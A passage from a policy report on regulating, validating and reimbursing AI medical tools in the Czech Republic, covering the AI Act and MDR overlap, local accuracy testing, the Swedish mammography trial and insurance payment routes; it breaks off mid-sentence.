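Makers object that the AI Act forces them to prove the same things twice. At ITAPA, a Slovak conference on digital technology, there was a warning that "double" certification could lead developers to seek approval outside the EU. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of software that helps pathologists detect cancer. Under the MDR, its maker already has to demonstrate clinical validity, follow the product after sale and manage its safety throughout its life. In the association's view, a separate procedure for the AI part would repeat this work without adding any meaningful check for patients. Small companies, which make up around 90 percent of the industry according to the European Commission, would feel the cost most.

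The adopted law addresses part of this complaint. Under the amended Article 43, the maker follows the device procedure and the notified body checks the AI requirements within it, so there is no second certification. Makers can also add the AI paperwork to the risk and quality management systems they already run for the MDR. The European Parliament and Council also argue that the two laws cover different risks. The AI Act deals with bias, unpredictable behaviour and lack of transparency, which are particular to AI.

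Makers still face two sets of requirements that partly overlap, since both laws require risk management, technical documentation and monitoring after sale. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where device law already protects patients equally well, so that makers can skip the duplicate requirements. The amount of extra work left will depend mostly on that decision. No maker has had to pass the combined assessment yet, so nobody has measured the burden, and the 12 to 18 months that ČSAIM's chair gave must mostly reflect the MDR. A shortage of assessors who understand AI could be a bigger problem than duplicate paperwork.

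Industry wanted to go further and take medical devices out of the AI Act's direct reach, so that any AI requirements would come through the MDR. Committees of the European Parliament supported this in early 2026. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objected that such devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose the meaningful duties attached to it. MedTech Europe replied that oversight would move into one coherent framework without weakening. The main question is whether the MDR would take over equivalent duties, and when. For machinery, where the EU did make this move, the Commission must write the AI requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. For medical devices, the member states' preference for keeping both laws prevailed, as MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* reported.

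### The pending reform of the MDR

The dispute has now moved to a revision of the MDR. The Commission proposed it on 16 December 2025 to reduce the regulatory burden on device makers, according to a European Parliament summary (2025). Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) explains that the revision would make the device rules the primary framework for medical AI. This would give industry much of what it failed to get from the omnibus.

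According to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, the Commission also wants to change Rule 11 so that software with little effect on patients is not placed in an unnecessarily high class. This could matter as much as the change of framework. If a tool moved from class IIa to class I, its maker would no longer need a notified body, and the tool would normally stop being high-risk under the AI Act, which would remove both outside checks.

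By early December 2026 the European Parliament's public health committee had adopted its position, as Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reported. The committee largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a final text. Until they do, makers have to prepare under the present rules for the duties that take effect in August 2028, and any guidance the Czech ministry writes on the AI Act in 2027 may need rewriting before then.

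## How to tell whether a certified tool works in a given hospital

Validation means showing that a tool is accurate and useful for the patients and in the place where it will be used. Certification cannot show this, because the notified body assesses the maker's evidence, not the tool's performance in a particular hospital. A hospital considering a program that reads chest X-rays has to answer four separate questions.

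| Question | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| Is the tool certified for this use? | The certificate and the purpose stated in the instructions |
| Is it accurate? | A study comparing its output with confirmed diagnoses, on patients whose data the maker did not use for training |
| Is it accurate on these patients and machines? | The same comparison on the hospital's own patients |
| Does it improve care? | A comparison of patients' health, waiting times or doctors' workload with and without the tool |

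Under the strategy, providers are to choose tools by clinical benefit, safety, cost and data protection, Domácí Politika reported. Only the first two concern whether a tool works. Clinical benefit means that the tool improves care, and safety covers certification and at least part of accuracy, since a missed tumour harms the patient. None of the criteria mentions accuracy on local patients and machines. A hospital could treat that as part of safety, but it could also decide that a certificate and a foreign study are enough.

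### Sensitivity, specificity and false alarms

Two numbers usually describe a tool's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom the tool flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people whom it does not flag. Even if both are 90 percent, the chance that a flagged patient is ill also depends on prevalence, the share of tested patients who have the disease.

Suppose a specialist centre and a general practice each use this tool on 1,000 patients. Ten percent of the patients at the centre are ill, compared with 1 percent at the practice.

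| | Specialist centre | General practice |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 100 | 10 |
| Healthy patients | 900 | 990 |
| True alarms | 90 | 9 |
| False alarms | 90 | 99 |
| Ill patients missed | 10 | 1 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 50% | 8.3% |

An alarm in the centre is right half the time, while in the practice it is right one time in twelve, although the tool is exactly the same. The share of alarms that are true is called the positive predictive value. For sensitivity *s*, specificity *c* and prevalence *p*, it is

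*s* × *p* / (*s* × *p* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *p*))

For the practice this gives 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099), so 8.3 percent of its alarms are true. To make half of them true, the maker would have to raise specificity from 90 to 99.1 percent, which would cut the false alarms from 99 to 9.

False alarms also tend to do more harm in general practice. A hospital doctor can compare the image with earlier ones or order a CT scan in the same building. A general practitioner has to refer the patient to a specialist, and eleven out of twelve such patients would wait and worry needlessly and lengthen the queue for the twelfth. False alarms are a problem in hospitals too. Kajzar pointed out on Root.cz that a radiologist dealing with too many false positives gets through less work and makes more mistakes. The slides for *7. jednání* (2025), a meeting of the national council for electronic healthcare (Národní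 rada elektronického zdravotnictví), list false findings among the risks of AI.

When a disease is rare, a tool's negative results look more impressive than they are. Of the 892 patients in the practice who set off no alarm, 891 are healthy, or 99.9 percent. But a tool that never raised an alarm would be right about 990 of the 1,000 patients, and its maker could truthfully advertise it as 99 percent accurate.

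Many tools calculate a score and raise an alarm when it passes a cut-off. A practice can raise the cut-off to get fewer false alarms, but the tool will then miss more ill patients. The doctor can also use the tool only on patients with symptoms or risk factors. If 5 percent of those patients were ill, about 32 percent of the alarms would be true.

### Different patients and different machines

The example optimistically assumes that the tool keeps its 90 percent everywhere. Patients often come to a specialist centre because another doctor has already seen something suspicious. In general practice, tumours may be smaller and harder to see, so sensitivity may fall. Specificity could rise, because fewer patients have other lung diseases that look like a tumour. Kajzar warns on Root.cz that a model trained on patients of American university clinics can fail in Czech primary care, where habits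 and demographics differ.

A tool's accuracy can also depend on the X-ray machine, because machines differ in contrast, noise and how they process the image. A model can even learn a shortcut that works in only one hospital. Suppose the hospital that supplied the training data X-rayed its sickest patients in bed, with a portable machine. The model might partly learn to recognise portable images instead of pneumonia. It would then score well in that hospital and badly in one that uses a portable machine for everyone.

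The ministry's guideline on AI in clinical practice, published in *Věstník Ministerstva zdravotnictví České republiky* (2025), addresses whether a tool works in a given hospital only as a principle. It adopts six principles from FUTURE-AI, an international framework for trustworthy medical AI. One of them, universality, requires tools to be usable in different clinical settings, under different technical conditions and by different users. Under the guideline, hospitals must also keep to the maker's stated limits. But a tool can perform badly even within those limits, and the guideline includes no test to detect this.

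### The Czech results on display

The ministry's survey slides show magnetic resonance scan times falling by 43 percent in one example (4:02 to 2:19) and by 65 percent in the other (4:35 to 1:35). Another ministry slide shows the error in estimating children's bone age falling from ±8 to ±4 months. The slides cite no study or method for these results, so a hospital can't tell from them what to expect with its own patients.

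A full magnetic resonance examination normally takes much longer than four minutes, so the times probably refer to single sequences, the sets of images that make up an examination. Shortening one sequence by three minutes saves a tenth of a 30-minute appointment, while shortening five sequences by three minutes each saves half. The hospital would therefore need to measure how many patients it examines in a day before and after it starts using the tool. It would also need to check that the faster images are as good, for instance by having radiologists read fast and slow images of the same patients without knowing which is which.

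Bone age is an estimate of how mature a child's skeleton is, usually made from an X-ray of the hand. Doctors use it when a child grows unusually slowly or quickly. Halving the error would be useful, but the tool's precision depends on what the "±" means. If it is a standard deviation, roughly a third of the estimates would still be off by more than four months. If it is a limit that covers nearly all children, the standard deviation is only about two months. No test reveals a child's true bone age, so developers normally compare the tool with experts' readings. If a tool is trained on one group of experts' readings, its estimates will tend to match theirs, even if experts at another hospital read the same images differently.

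In the post carried by Zdrávko ČR, the minister also mentioned help with findings a doctor might miss. To judge that benefit, a hospital would need to know how many additional findings later proved real and how many false alarms its doctors had to review.

The case count Volný reported for the stroke software shows that Czech centres use it, but not that its results were correct or that patients were treated sooner. To check whether treatment became faster, the centres could compare the time from scan to treatment before and after they introduced the software. Ideally, they would also compare the change with that at centres not yet using it, because stroke care may have been getting faster anyway.

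### The Swedish mammography trial

The evidence for AI in breast screening is much stronger. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports on a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. In one group, two radiologists read the images without AI, which was the standard procedure. In the other, radiologists had AI support. The software gave each examination a risk score, then one radiologist read the low-risk examinations and two read the high-risk ones.

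Women were assigned to the groups at random, so the groups should have been alike in age, breast density and everything else that affects cancer risk. Any sizeable difference in results therefore most likely came from how radiologists read the images. Simply comparing hospitals with and without AI could not establish this, because hospitals that buy AI early may also have better equipment or more experienced staff.

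Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for two radiologists without it, without raising more false alarms. Interim results had also shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent.

Nobody knows about every cancer in the 106,000 women, so the researchers counted the cancers found at screening and those that came to light before the next screening, known as interval cancers. Sensitivity is the share of this total found at screening. A tool can raise sensitivity without helping anyone if the extra cancers it finds grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman.

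A fall in interval cancers would be more convincing, since these are the cancers that screening did not catch in time. They were 12 percent less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial gives good reason to think that radiologists with AI find more cancers with less work, though it doesn't yet show that fewer women die.

Czech doctors want to use AI in much the same way. Jan Daneš, who founded the Czech breast screening programme, told Rodriguez (2026), in *Jak mění medicínu umělá inteligence?*, that until now two specialists have had to check every image and that AI will replace one of them. If Czech sites removed the second radiologist even for women with a high risk score, they would be doing something the Swedish trial did not test. The trial's results also apply only to the software it used, so a hospital that buys Carebot's mammography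 program would need evidence about that program.

Demanding a trial of 106,000 women for every tool would be unreasonable. A tool that sorts images by urgency, with a radiologist still reading all of them, can do less harm than one that replaces a radiologist's reading. Once a good trial exists, a hospital only needs to check that the tool performs on its own patients roughly as it did in the trial.

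### The ministry's guidelines so far

The ministry planned three advisory guidelines on AI, one each for general use, clinical practice and implementation, according to slides from the Národní rada elektronického zdravotnictví.

The first, Ministerstvo zdravotnictví's *Metodický pokyn pro poskytovatele zdravotních služeb k využívání umělé inteligence* (2025), came out in June 2025 and deals with administrative tools, such as transcription, shift planning and chatbots. It advises staff to use only tools that their provider has approved and to check facts and figures against independent sources. This advice is sensible for a drafted letter, but a hospital couldn't use it to find out how often a transcription program gets the dose of a medicine wrong.

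The clinical guideline followed in November 2025. In it, the health ministry recommends that every proposal to use AI go through an internal approval process, which "may include" an assessment of the technical documentation, clinical validation and compliance with the law. The guideline sets no minimum accuracy and no rule for withdrawing a tool. It also doesn't require a test on local patients, so a hospital could follow it fully and start using a certified tool without having tried it on any of its own images.

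The implementation guideline was still in preparation in April 2026, when the health ministry answered an information request. Despite its name, it may not fill the gap, because the slides from October 2025 describe it as a document for IT staff about connecting AI to a hospital's infrastructure, with an emphasis on cybersecurity.

Guidelines are among the main subjects of the first action plans, so the ministry could take on validation in the first half of 2027.

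### Building a local test

A useful procedure would start with a local test set, a collection of the hospital's past cases with reliable diagnoses. The radiologist's original report is not reliable enough by itself, because if the tool found a tumour that the radiologist had missed, the comparison would count it as a false alarm. Biopsies, later examinations or a panel of experts are more reliable. The cases must also be new to the tool, so if the maker trained it on the hospital's own archive, the hospital has to use more recent images.

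Sample size is a bigger obstacle. If a hospital tests a tool on 30 patients with lung tumours and the tool flags 27, the measured sensitivity is 90 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 74 to 97 percent. If the tool flagged 180 out of 200, the interval would run from about 85 to 93 percent. A hospital that wanted to be reasonably sure of at least 85 percent sensitivity would therefore need about 200 patients with the disease. If 1 percent of its patients have it, the hospital would have to search the records of 20,000 people to find them.

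Most regional hospitals could not do this for one tool, let alone several, which is perhaps the best argument for a common procedure. Hospitals that use the same definitions and the same kind of reference diagnosis can pool their cases. A small hospital could then rely on the pooled result and test the tool on a few dozen of its own cases, enough to reveal a gross failure such as an inability to process images from an old machine.

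A hospital can deliberately include many ill patients in its test set to make sensitivity easier to measure, but it can't take the share of true alarms directly from that set. If half the patients in the set were ill, 90 percent of the alarms from the tool in the earlier example would be true, compared with 8.3 percent in the general practice.

After the test on past cases, the hospital can run the tool on new patients for a few weeks without showing doctors the output. This shows practical problems that don't appear in a tidy archive, such as images that the tool rejects or results that arrive after the doctor has finished the report.

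It is unclear when such testing becomes a clinical investigation in the legal sense. The clinical guideline from Ministerstvo zdravotnictví describes three kinds:

- Investigations before a device goes on the market need SÚKL's permission.
- Investigations of a device that already has a CE mark answer specific questions about its safety or performance within its approved purpose. The organiser must notify SÚKL 30 days ahead if patients undergo additional invasive or burdensome procedures.
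- Investigations for other scientific or clinical reasons go to SÚKL for assessment.

The guideline doesn't place a hospital's own check of a tool it has bought in any of these categories. A test on stored images is unlikely to cause trouble. But if doctors saw the AI output for only some patients, the hospital's lawyers might well ask for SÚKL's opinion first. A common procedure that settled this would save hospitals from asking separately.

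### Setting thresholds in advance

A test is of little use unless the hospital has decided beforehand what result would make it reject the tool. Otherwise it is tempting to accept any result, especially after months of contract negotiations. Before the test, the hospital needs to set a minimum sensitivity, a maximum number of false alarms per 1,000 patients, and the tool's cut-off score.

The right thresholds depend on how a program is used. If it only moves suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue, a radiologist still reads the rest, so a miss delays the reading. A miss is more serious when the program replaces the second reader of a mammogram, because only the remaining reader can then catch the tumour. The ministry could therefore set thresholds by type of use, and professional societies would have to help choose them.

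The current guideline leaves this to the individual doctor. It advises caution when a tool gives a low probability or several equally likely diagnoses. In such cases the doctor can order another examination, ask a colleague or compare the result with that of another AI tool. A second AI tool is a limited check, since two tools trained on similar data may make the same mistake.

### After the tool is running

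An update may change how well a tool performs after it has passed the hospital's test. The health ministry advises users to read the maker's notes on each update and to watch for changes in how the tool behaves. Users would notice a new screen layout this way, but probably not a drop in sensitivity of five percentage points. The hospital could instead run each new version on its old test set before switching over and compare the results case by case, because two versions can have the same overall sensitivity but miss different patients. The same test makes sense when the hospital replaces a scanner.

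Between updates, the simplest check is to track how often the tool raises an alarm. In the earlier example, it did so for 108 of 1,000 patients in general practice. If that number rose to 180 with the same mix of patients, specificity would have fallen to about 83 percent, but if the practice had started seeing sicker patients, the tool might still be working well. A rise is therefore a reason for the practice to investigate, since the alarm count alone cannot distinguish between the two causes.

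Missed patients are harder to count because the tool doesn't flag them. The hospital would have to recheck a random sample of images that the tool had passed as clear, or look for patients who were diagnosed later. The clinical guideline recommends storing the AI output in the patient's record together with the doctor's own assessment. A hospital that does this can count how often the two disagreed and check which was right. The guideline also recommends regular meetings at which doctors discuss disputed cases and pass what they learn to the tool's maker.

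Incident reporting is the most developed part of the guideline. Incidents include wrong recommendations with a clinical effect and failures to detect a condition the tool should have recognised. Staff report them to their superior and the cybersecurity manager. If the tool is a medical device, the hospital must also report serious incidents to the maker and follow SÚKL's reporting system. The guideline recommends that hospitals keep their own record of minor errors, which can be an early sign of a larger problem.

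The cybersecurity manager is to consult medical technology staff, IT and possibly the data protection officer, but the guideline doesn't mention a doctor from the relevant field, who would be best able to judge whether the tool had missed a tumour. Hospitals also have no common place to share minor errors. If five hospitals each see a tool miss the same type of fracture once, each may put it down to bad luck, and only the maker could see the pattern.

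A stopping rule would define when the hospital switches a tool off. The guideline allows, and sometimes requires, a doctor to disregard an individual output, but it sets no threshold for switching off the whole tool. The AI Act includes a duty to stop using a tool that appears dangerous, but it sets no numerical threshold either.

Such a rule has to allow for more than one miss, because even a good tool misses some patients. In the general practice example, a tool with 90 percent sensitivity would be expected to miss one patient out of ten. It would miss four out of ten by chance only about 1 percent of the time, so four misses would be a reasonable point to suspend it and investigate. The rule also has to name the person who can suspend the tool, and the department needs a plan for working without it. If a breast screening site has already let its second reader go, switching off the AI may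 mean cancelling appointments.

### Who would do the testing

In the survey of 33 hospitals, IT departments had the largest role in AI. According to the NCEZ press release, they mostly decide on deployment, with a share of 49.1 percent. The slides shown to Národní rada elektronického zdravotnictví give the same percentage for their involvement in the use of AI, which is a weaker claim. In either case, an IT department needs a radiologist to judge whether a program finds tumours, though it can judge for itself whether the program works with the image archive.

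Several bodies outside the hospital could help. The health ministry noted in its reply that the national e-health strategy for 2025–2035 envisages a competence centre for AI in healthcare, which would supply methods, legal frameworks and examples of good practice. The centre could also keep the pooled test cases and publish the results.

On 8 July 2026 the ministry also signed a memorandum with the Czech Association for Artificial Intelligence, the Czech Medical Association and the Institute for Postgraduate Medical Education. University of Ostrava's *A joint step towards safe AI in healthcare* (2026) lists pilot projects and the validation of AI tools' quality and safety among the memorandum's aims. The technology sector's involvement brings useful technical knowledge, but it would be better if companies had no say in whether their own products pass.

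VZP's director told Rodriguez that the fund will verify the effectiveness of new technologies in pilot projects instead of waiting for SÚKL's decision on payment, which can take several years. An insurer has good reason to check whether a tool improves care, since it would be paying for the tool. But a pilot without a comparison group will mostly show that doctors can use the tool, and VZP may also value savings more than an individual hospital would.

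Regional hospitals should take part early. The national council's slides name the hospital in Kyjov, which uses AI in radiology, diabetes care and magnetic resonance, as an example of good practice. If a procedure is too demanding for a regional hospital already enthusiastic about AI, the others will not manage it.

### Regulatory sandboxes

Tools without a CE mark need to be tested another way, and the planned regulatory sandboxes would be one option. Kajzar writes on Root.cz that the sandboxes should let developers test software under supervision without disproportionate bureaucracy.

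Under the AI Act, the developer and the authority agree on a plan for a limited period, and the authority advises on how to meet the law's requirements. At the end, the authority writes a report that the developer can use as evidence when seeking certification. A developer who follows the plan and the advice in good faith does not face fines under the Act for mistakes made during this period, but remains liable for any harm to patients. Under strict conditions, the developer may also reuse personal data collected for another purpose if the tool serves a public interest such as diagnosing disease.

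The law on medical devices still applies in a sandbox. The ministry's clinical guideline allows developers to test an unfinished tool on separate, anonymised data, but a test involving patients needs SÚKL's approval. A healthcare sandbox would therefore save developers little time unless SÚKL took part in it from the start. The Czech Standardization Agency, which is to oversee the national sandbox, has no comparable role in healthcare.

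The healthcare sandbox is still only a plan. Neither Kajzar nor the news reports on the strategy give an opening date, an operator or conditions of entry. Good results in a sandbox would show a tool's accuracy only in the hospitals that took part, so any other hospital would still have to test it on its own patients.

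## How an AI tool comes to be paid for by public insurance

A hospital that has tested a tool and wants to keep it needs money for the licence. Czech public insurance mostly pays providers for procedures and hospital stays, not for software. Insurers therefore pay separately for an AI tool only if a procedure that includes it has a code and a price.

Two health ministry decrees normally determine that price. The list of procedures (decree 134/1998) describes each procedure and gives it a number of points. The annual reimbursement decree sets the value of a point in crowns for each type of care. If an examination has 500 points and a point is worth 1.20 crowns, the provider receives 600 crowns, unless a limit on its total payments reduces the sum.

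### From proposal to payment

The ministry explained the procedure for adding to the list when it amended the list three years ago. According to Ministerstvo zdravotnictví's *Odůvodnění* (2023), it has these steps:

1. The ministry, a health insurance fund or a professional society proposes the new procedure. Software companies are not among the proposers, so a company has to persuade one of these bodies to act for it.
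2. The proposer fills in a registration sheet with a description of the procedure, the billing rules and the data for calculating the points. The sheet also has to assess how effective the procedure is and, where possible, compare it with existing ones.
3. The ministry publishes the proposal on its website for at least 30 days.
4. A working group discusses it. The group includes doctors, nurses, hospitals, insurers and the ministry, and meets at least once a quarter. It only advises the minister.
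5. The ministry amends the list, usually once a year.
6. Each fund decides which providers it will pay for the new procedure, and how much of it.

A hospital can still earn nothing from a tool on the list if its insurers have not included the procedure in its contract.

Before each yearly reimbursement decree, insurers and providers negotiate, and the ministry sets the terms where they fail to agree. For 2026 they negotiated from 30 January to 19 June 2025 and agreed in only 3 of 15 types of care (gynaecology, dentistry and pharmacy), according to the health ministry (Ministerstvo zdravotnictví). In radiology, where Czech providers use AI most, the two sides drafted a joint proposal but did not approve it as an agreement. The minister sent out the draft decree for 2027 in September 2026, and Ryšavá (2026), in *Nová mapa operací i méně endoprotéz*, expected complaints mainly from large hospitals.

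### Why it takes three to five years

On Root.cz, Kajzar puts the wait between a new procedure's approval and its entry in the reimbursement decree at three to five years, but he gives no breakdown.

The official calendar accounts for only part of this. If a professional society submits a registration sheet in October 2026, the working group could discuss it at two or three meetings in 2027, the ministry could include it in an amendment valid from January 2028, and the funds could sign contracts that spring. The process would then take about a year and a half, plus another year if the tool missed one amendment.

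The rest of the time is probably spent gathering evidence and disagreeing about content and price. The 2023 amendment included 33 updated procedures in gastroenterology, which the health ministry described as the result of long and repeated negotiations. Some of the old registration sheets still listed optical endoscopes that clinics had replaced with video ones. Insurers and doctors needed that long to agree on equipment already in use, so a new kind of software could easily take longer.

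AI also fits poorly with how the ministry calculates points, which depend partly on the minutes staff spend on a procedure. A tool that halves a doctor's reading time could in principle lower the procedure's price, and the hospital that bought the software would then lose income by using it.

### Screening for diabetic retinopathy

In mid-2026, public insurance was paying for only one AI service, screening for diabetic retinopathy, according to ČSAIM's chair in POSITIV. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Most patients notice nothing until it is advanced, and treatment is better at preventing loss of sight than at restoring it. Doctors therefore recommend regular checks, but only 60 percent of Czech patients with diabetes have them, according to *Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* (Němčanský, Studnička and colleagues,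 2023).

The service lets patients have their eyes checked at the diabetes clinic they already attend. Staff photograph the back of both eyes with a special camera. The software gives one of three results: signs of retinopathy, no signs, or an image it cannot evaluate. After a positive result, the clinic refers the patient to an ophthalmologist, who decides what further examination is needed. The software does not measure how well the patient sees. Němčanský and colleagues recommend testing vision as well, and referring patients whose vision is poor or worsening, whatever the photographs show.

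The best-known Czech software for detecting diabetic retinopathy is Aireen. Šín and other Czech doctors compared it with general ophthalmologists and retina specialists in 1,274 patients, 31.9 percent of whom had retinopathy. They used the verdict of a three-member expert committee as the correct answer. Ophthalmology Times' *Analysis of an AI system for improved detection of diabetic retinopathy* reported that Aireen had higher sensitivity and specificity than either group. The doctors were judging photographs, though, and an ophthalmologist who examines the patient in person has more information.

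Kvapil's *Diagnostika diabetické retinopatie* puts sensitivity and specificity at 85 to 90 percent. If both were 90 percent and the share of ill patients were the same as in the Aireen study, 81 percent of alarms would be true. The share of true alarms would be lower in routine screening, which excludes people already diagnosed with retinopathy. If 10 percent of the remaining patients were ill, 50 percent of alarms would be true at the upper end of Kvapil's range and 39 percent at the lower end.

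This is acceptable for screening, where a false alarm leads to one visit to an ophthalmologist. Out of 1,000 patients, the software would refer 180 to 220 and miss 10 to 15 of the 100 who were ill. Němčanský and colleagues warned that Czech ophthalmologists were not ready for a sudden rise in referrals. But if 600 of those 1,000 patients already see an ophthalmologist regularly, and the photograph replaces the routine visit, ophthalmologists would have fewer patients to see. They would have more only if patients also kept their routine appointments, or if the clinics mainly photographed people who had not been seeing an ophthalmologist.

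### The code, the price and the conditions

VZP introduced the codes for this screening in 2022. Smaller funds can use them too, and the billing rules in ZP Škoda's *Informace pro poskytovatele v odbornosti 103*, a notice from one such fund to diabetes clinics, are quite detailed:

| Rule | Content |
|---|---|
| Codes | 13117 for a positive result, 13118 for a negative one, 13119 for an image that the software cannot evaluate |
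| Price | 780 crowns for both eyes |
| Who may bill | Outpatient diabetes clinics with a certificate from the Czech Diabetes Society |
| Equipment | A digital camera costing at least 500,000 crowns and software certified as a class II medical device |
| Frequency | Once a year per patient |
| Excluded patients | Those with known retinopathy or clouding of the eye, such as an advanced cataract |

A clinic has to bill 641 examinations to recover the price of the cheapest permitted camera, not counting the cost of software and staff. That is manageable for a large diabetes clinic but probably not for a small one.

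The price is the same for positive and negative results, so a clinic has no financial incentive to report false positives. Payments for unreadable images may not exceed 10 percent of what the clinic receives for the positive and negative codes combined. If it bills 200 readable examinations, the fund will pay for at most 20 unreadable ones. The cap encourages careful photography, but it could also discourage a clinic from trying to examine patients whose eyes are hard to photograph.

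The rules do not name Aireen, and any maker with suitable certification can sell to these clinics. However, Aireen's results are not evidence that a competitor's software works.

Each code is labelled "(VZP)", which suggests that the insurers created it themselves, outside the ministry's list. They have done so elsewhere, as OZP's *Informace pro odb. 002* (2024), a notice from another fund, shows. It announced new VZP codes for eye checks in children after paediatricians negotiated with the insurers. Those codes have a price of zero and are used only to collect statistics. So the one AI service that insurance pays for seems to have avoided the slow procedure described above.

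Neither the Škoda fund nor ČSAIM's chair gives the number of patients screened. The funds must know it, since they are billed for every examination. Roughly a million Czechs have diabetes, so screening all of them once a year would cost about 780 million crowns. The exclusions would reduce that amount. Němčanský and colleagues wanted to extend the codes to ophthalmologists and later to general practitioners, which would reach more of the patients who now go unchecked.

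The screening is probably still the only AI service with its own payment. None of the November news reports on the strategy mentions another, although a fund could add one without a ministry decree.

### Hospital budgets, grants and patients' fees

Most other tools depend on the hospital's budget. Insurers generally pay for a hospital stay with one sum per case, whatever procedures it includes. Of the 53 new procedures in the 2023 amendment, 29 were for hospital stays, and the health ministry estimated their direct cost to insurers at zero for this reason. A code for AI reading of an inpatient's brain scan would therefore bring the hospital no extra money.

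If a hospital pays 600,000 crowns a year for a licence and uses the tool on 300 inpatients, each use costs 2,000 crowns. The hospital recovers that only if the tool saves it as much in staff time, further tests or days in bed. If the savings come later and elsewhere, for example because a patient needs less rehabilitation after a stroke, they go to the insurer, although the hospital paid for the licence.

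In outpatient care, by contrast, insurance funds pay for many procedures individually. The other 24 new procedures of 2023 were expected to cost a total of 121 to 126 million crowns a year, including 31.9 million for skin examinations with a hand-held magnifier, the largest item. The ministry noted that the number of points for a procedure does not affect the total money available, so a new payment for AI leaves less for other care.

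Grants can pay for development and trials. Volný, for example, lists a research project of the Czech technology agency TAČR in which he works with a private company. When a grant ends, the hospital must pay the licence fee from another source or stop using the tool.

Insurers also take part in pilots. The fund OZP and the healthcare group EUC have tested AI for reading mammograms, and OZP's *Zdraví on-line* (2025) reported that algorithms can raise the number of breast cancers found by more than 15 percent. If doctors had been finding 6 cancers per 1,000 women, that would be about one more per 1,000.

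Some mammography sites instead charge women an additional fee for an AI assessment of the image, ČSAIM's chair told POSITIV. Patients can't easily judge what they are paying for. Týden.cz reported Matěj Misař of Carebot as saying that when the company's mammography software marks an examination as negative, it is right 99.6 percent of the time. But if 6 in 1,000 screened women have cancer, software that marked every examination as negative would be right 99.4 percent of the time.

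Misař put the number of mammography screenings at more than a million a year. Even an insurance payment of 100 crowns per image would cost over 100 million crowns a year, nearly as much as the 24 outpatient procedures of 2023 combined. An insurer has good reason to ask for strong evidence before agreeing to pay.

### The proposed fast track

The strategy proposes a faster route to reimbursement, called the "Fast Track" in English, according to Kajzar on Root.cz. He explains it using foreign models, in which insurance pays for a digital application for a limited time if it meets basic safety and regulatory conditions. The maker collects data on the application's benefit while doctors and patients use it. If the benefit is confirmed, payment becomes permanent. Otherwise, the application drops out of the system.

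Kajzar is the only commentator to give this much detail. Domácí Politika, working from the ministry's press release, mentioned only a clearer procedure for the documents that support a request for payment. This is a much smaller promise, which the ministry could keep by publishing a better form and a list of required studies, without paying for anything provisionally. The price, the length of payment, the types of software and the body that would decide are not yet settled, and the first action plans are to deal with the reimbursement rules.

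The ministry has already taken a step in this direction. In November 2026 it signed a memorandum with the Czech Medical Association, VZP and the association of the other funds on assessing innovations together (Kapuciánová, 2026, *Konec chaotického zavádění novinek v léčbě?*). The memorandum covers digital technologies and new procedures in hospitals, but not medicines. The ministry coordinates, the insurers assess the costs and payment, the medical societies judge the clinical side, and the minister's patient council gives the patients' view. Where evidence of benefit is still insufficient, the partners can run a pilot and collect data from practice. Kapuciánová does not mention who would pay for the tool during a pilot, which a fast track would have to specify.

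Provisional payment would have a precedent in the Czech Republic, where the law already allows time-limited reimbursement of highly innovative medicines while their makers collect more data.

### Germany's DiGA and France's PECAN

Kajzar names two models and calls both successful. In Germany, doctors have been able to prescribe digital health applications (DiGA) at insurers' expense since 2020, including programs for depression, insomnia and back pain. France has had a scheme for early payment, PECAN, since 2023.

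| | DiGA | PECAN |
|---|---|---|
| Software covered | Applications that patients use, alone or together with a clinician | Digital therapies and software for monitoring patients remotely |
| Who decides | The federal institute for medicines and medical devices | Ministers, on the advice of the national health authority |
| Conditions at the start | CE mark, data protection and security, first data suggesting a benefit, a plan for a study | CE mark, security and compatibility with other systems, first data suggesting an innovation, a study under way |
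| Provisional payment | 12 months, with a possible extension of up to 12 more | 12 months, with no extension |
| Evidence for permanent payment | A comparative study | Study results good enough for the ordinary assessment |
| Starting price | The maker sets it, within ceilings | The state sets a flat rate |
| Later price | The maker negotiates it with the insurers' association | The maker negotiates it with the state's pricing committee |

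In Germany, low-risk and medium-risk devices (classes I and IIa) can receive provisional payment. Since 2024 Germany has also accepted class IIb devices, but it pays for them only after their makers prove a medical benefit. For classes I and IIa, the benefit can be medical or an improvement in how patients manage their illness and get care.

In France, the maker of a digital therapy can receive at most about 780 euros per patient in the provisional year. Makers must apply for permanent payment within the first six months of that year for digital therapies, and within the first nine for remote monitoring. A company that waits for provisional payment before starting its study is unlikely to finish it in time to apply.

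By the end of 2024 Germany had admitted almost 70 applications and removed fewer than a dozen, and more than half of the rest had permanent status. This at least shows that companies will apply and that many can produce a study. France had admitted only a handful by mid-2025, so it seems too early for Kajzar to call the French scheme a success.

### Does provisional payment solve the problem?

The first argument for provisional payment is that software becomes outdated before the state can approve payment for it. Kajzar argues that a model will be outdated after five years. This is true of a particular version, but a billing code does not have to name one. The retinopathy codes refer to "computer analysis of digital images", so a clinic could replace its 2022 software with a better version without changing the code. Updates affect the evidence more than the code, because a study of an old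 version may not apply to the new one. Provisional payment doesn't remove that problem.

The delay itself is a better argument for a fast track. If a tool works, patients go without it for three to five years, and a small company may run out of money in the meantime. A fast track would help if it shortened the slow steps. But if most of the time goes on gathering evidence and persuading a professional society to propose the procedure, faster handling at the ministry would save only months.

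Supporters also expect everyday use to produce good evidence, and for some questions it does. An insurer could use its bills to compare 1,000 patients at clinics that have a retinal camera with 1,000 at clinics that do not. A rise from 60 to 75 percent in the share who get a yearly eye check would be easy to detect, because the standard error of the difference would be about 2 percentage points.

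Loss of sight is a much harder outcome to study. Suppose 2 in 1,000 patients a year lose much of their sight and screening would halve this. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need

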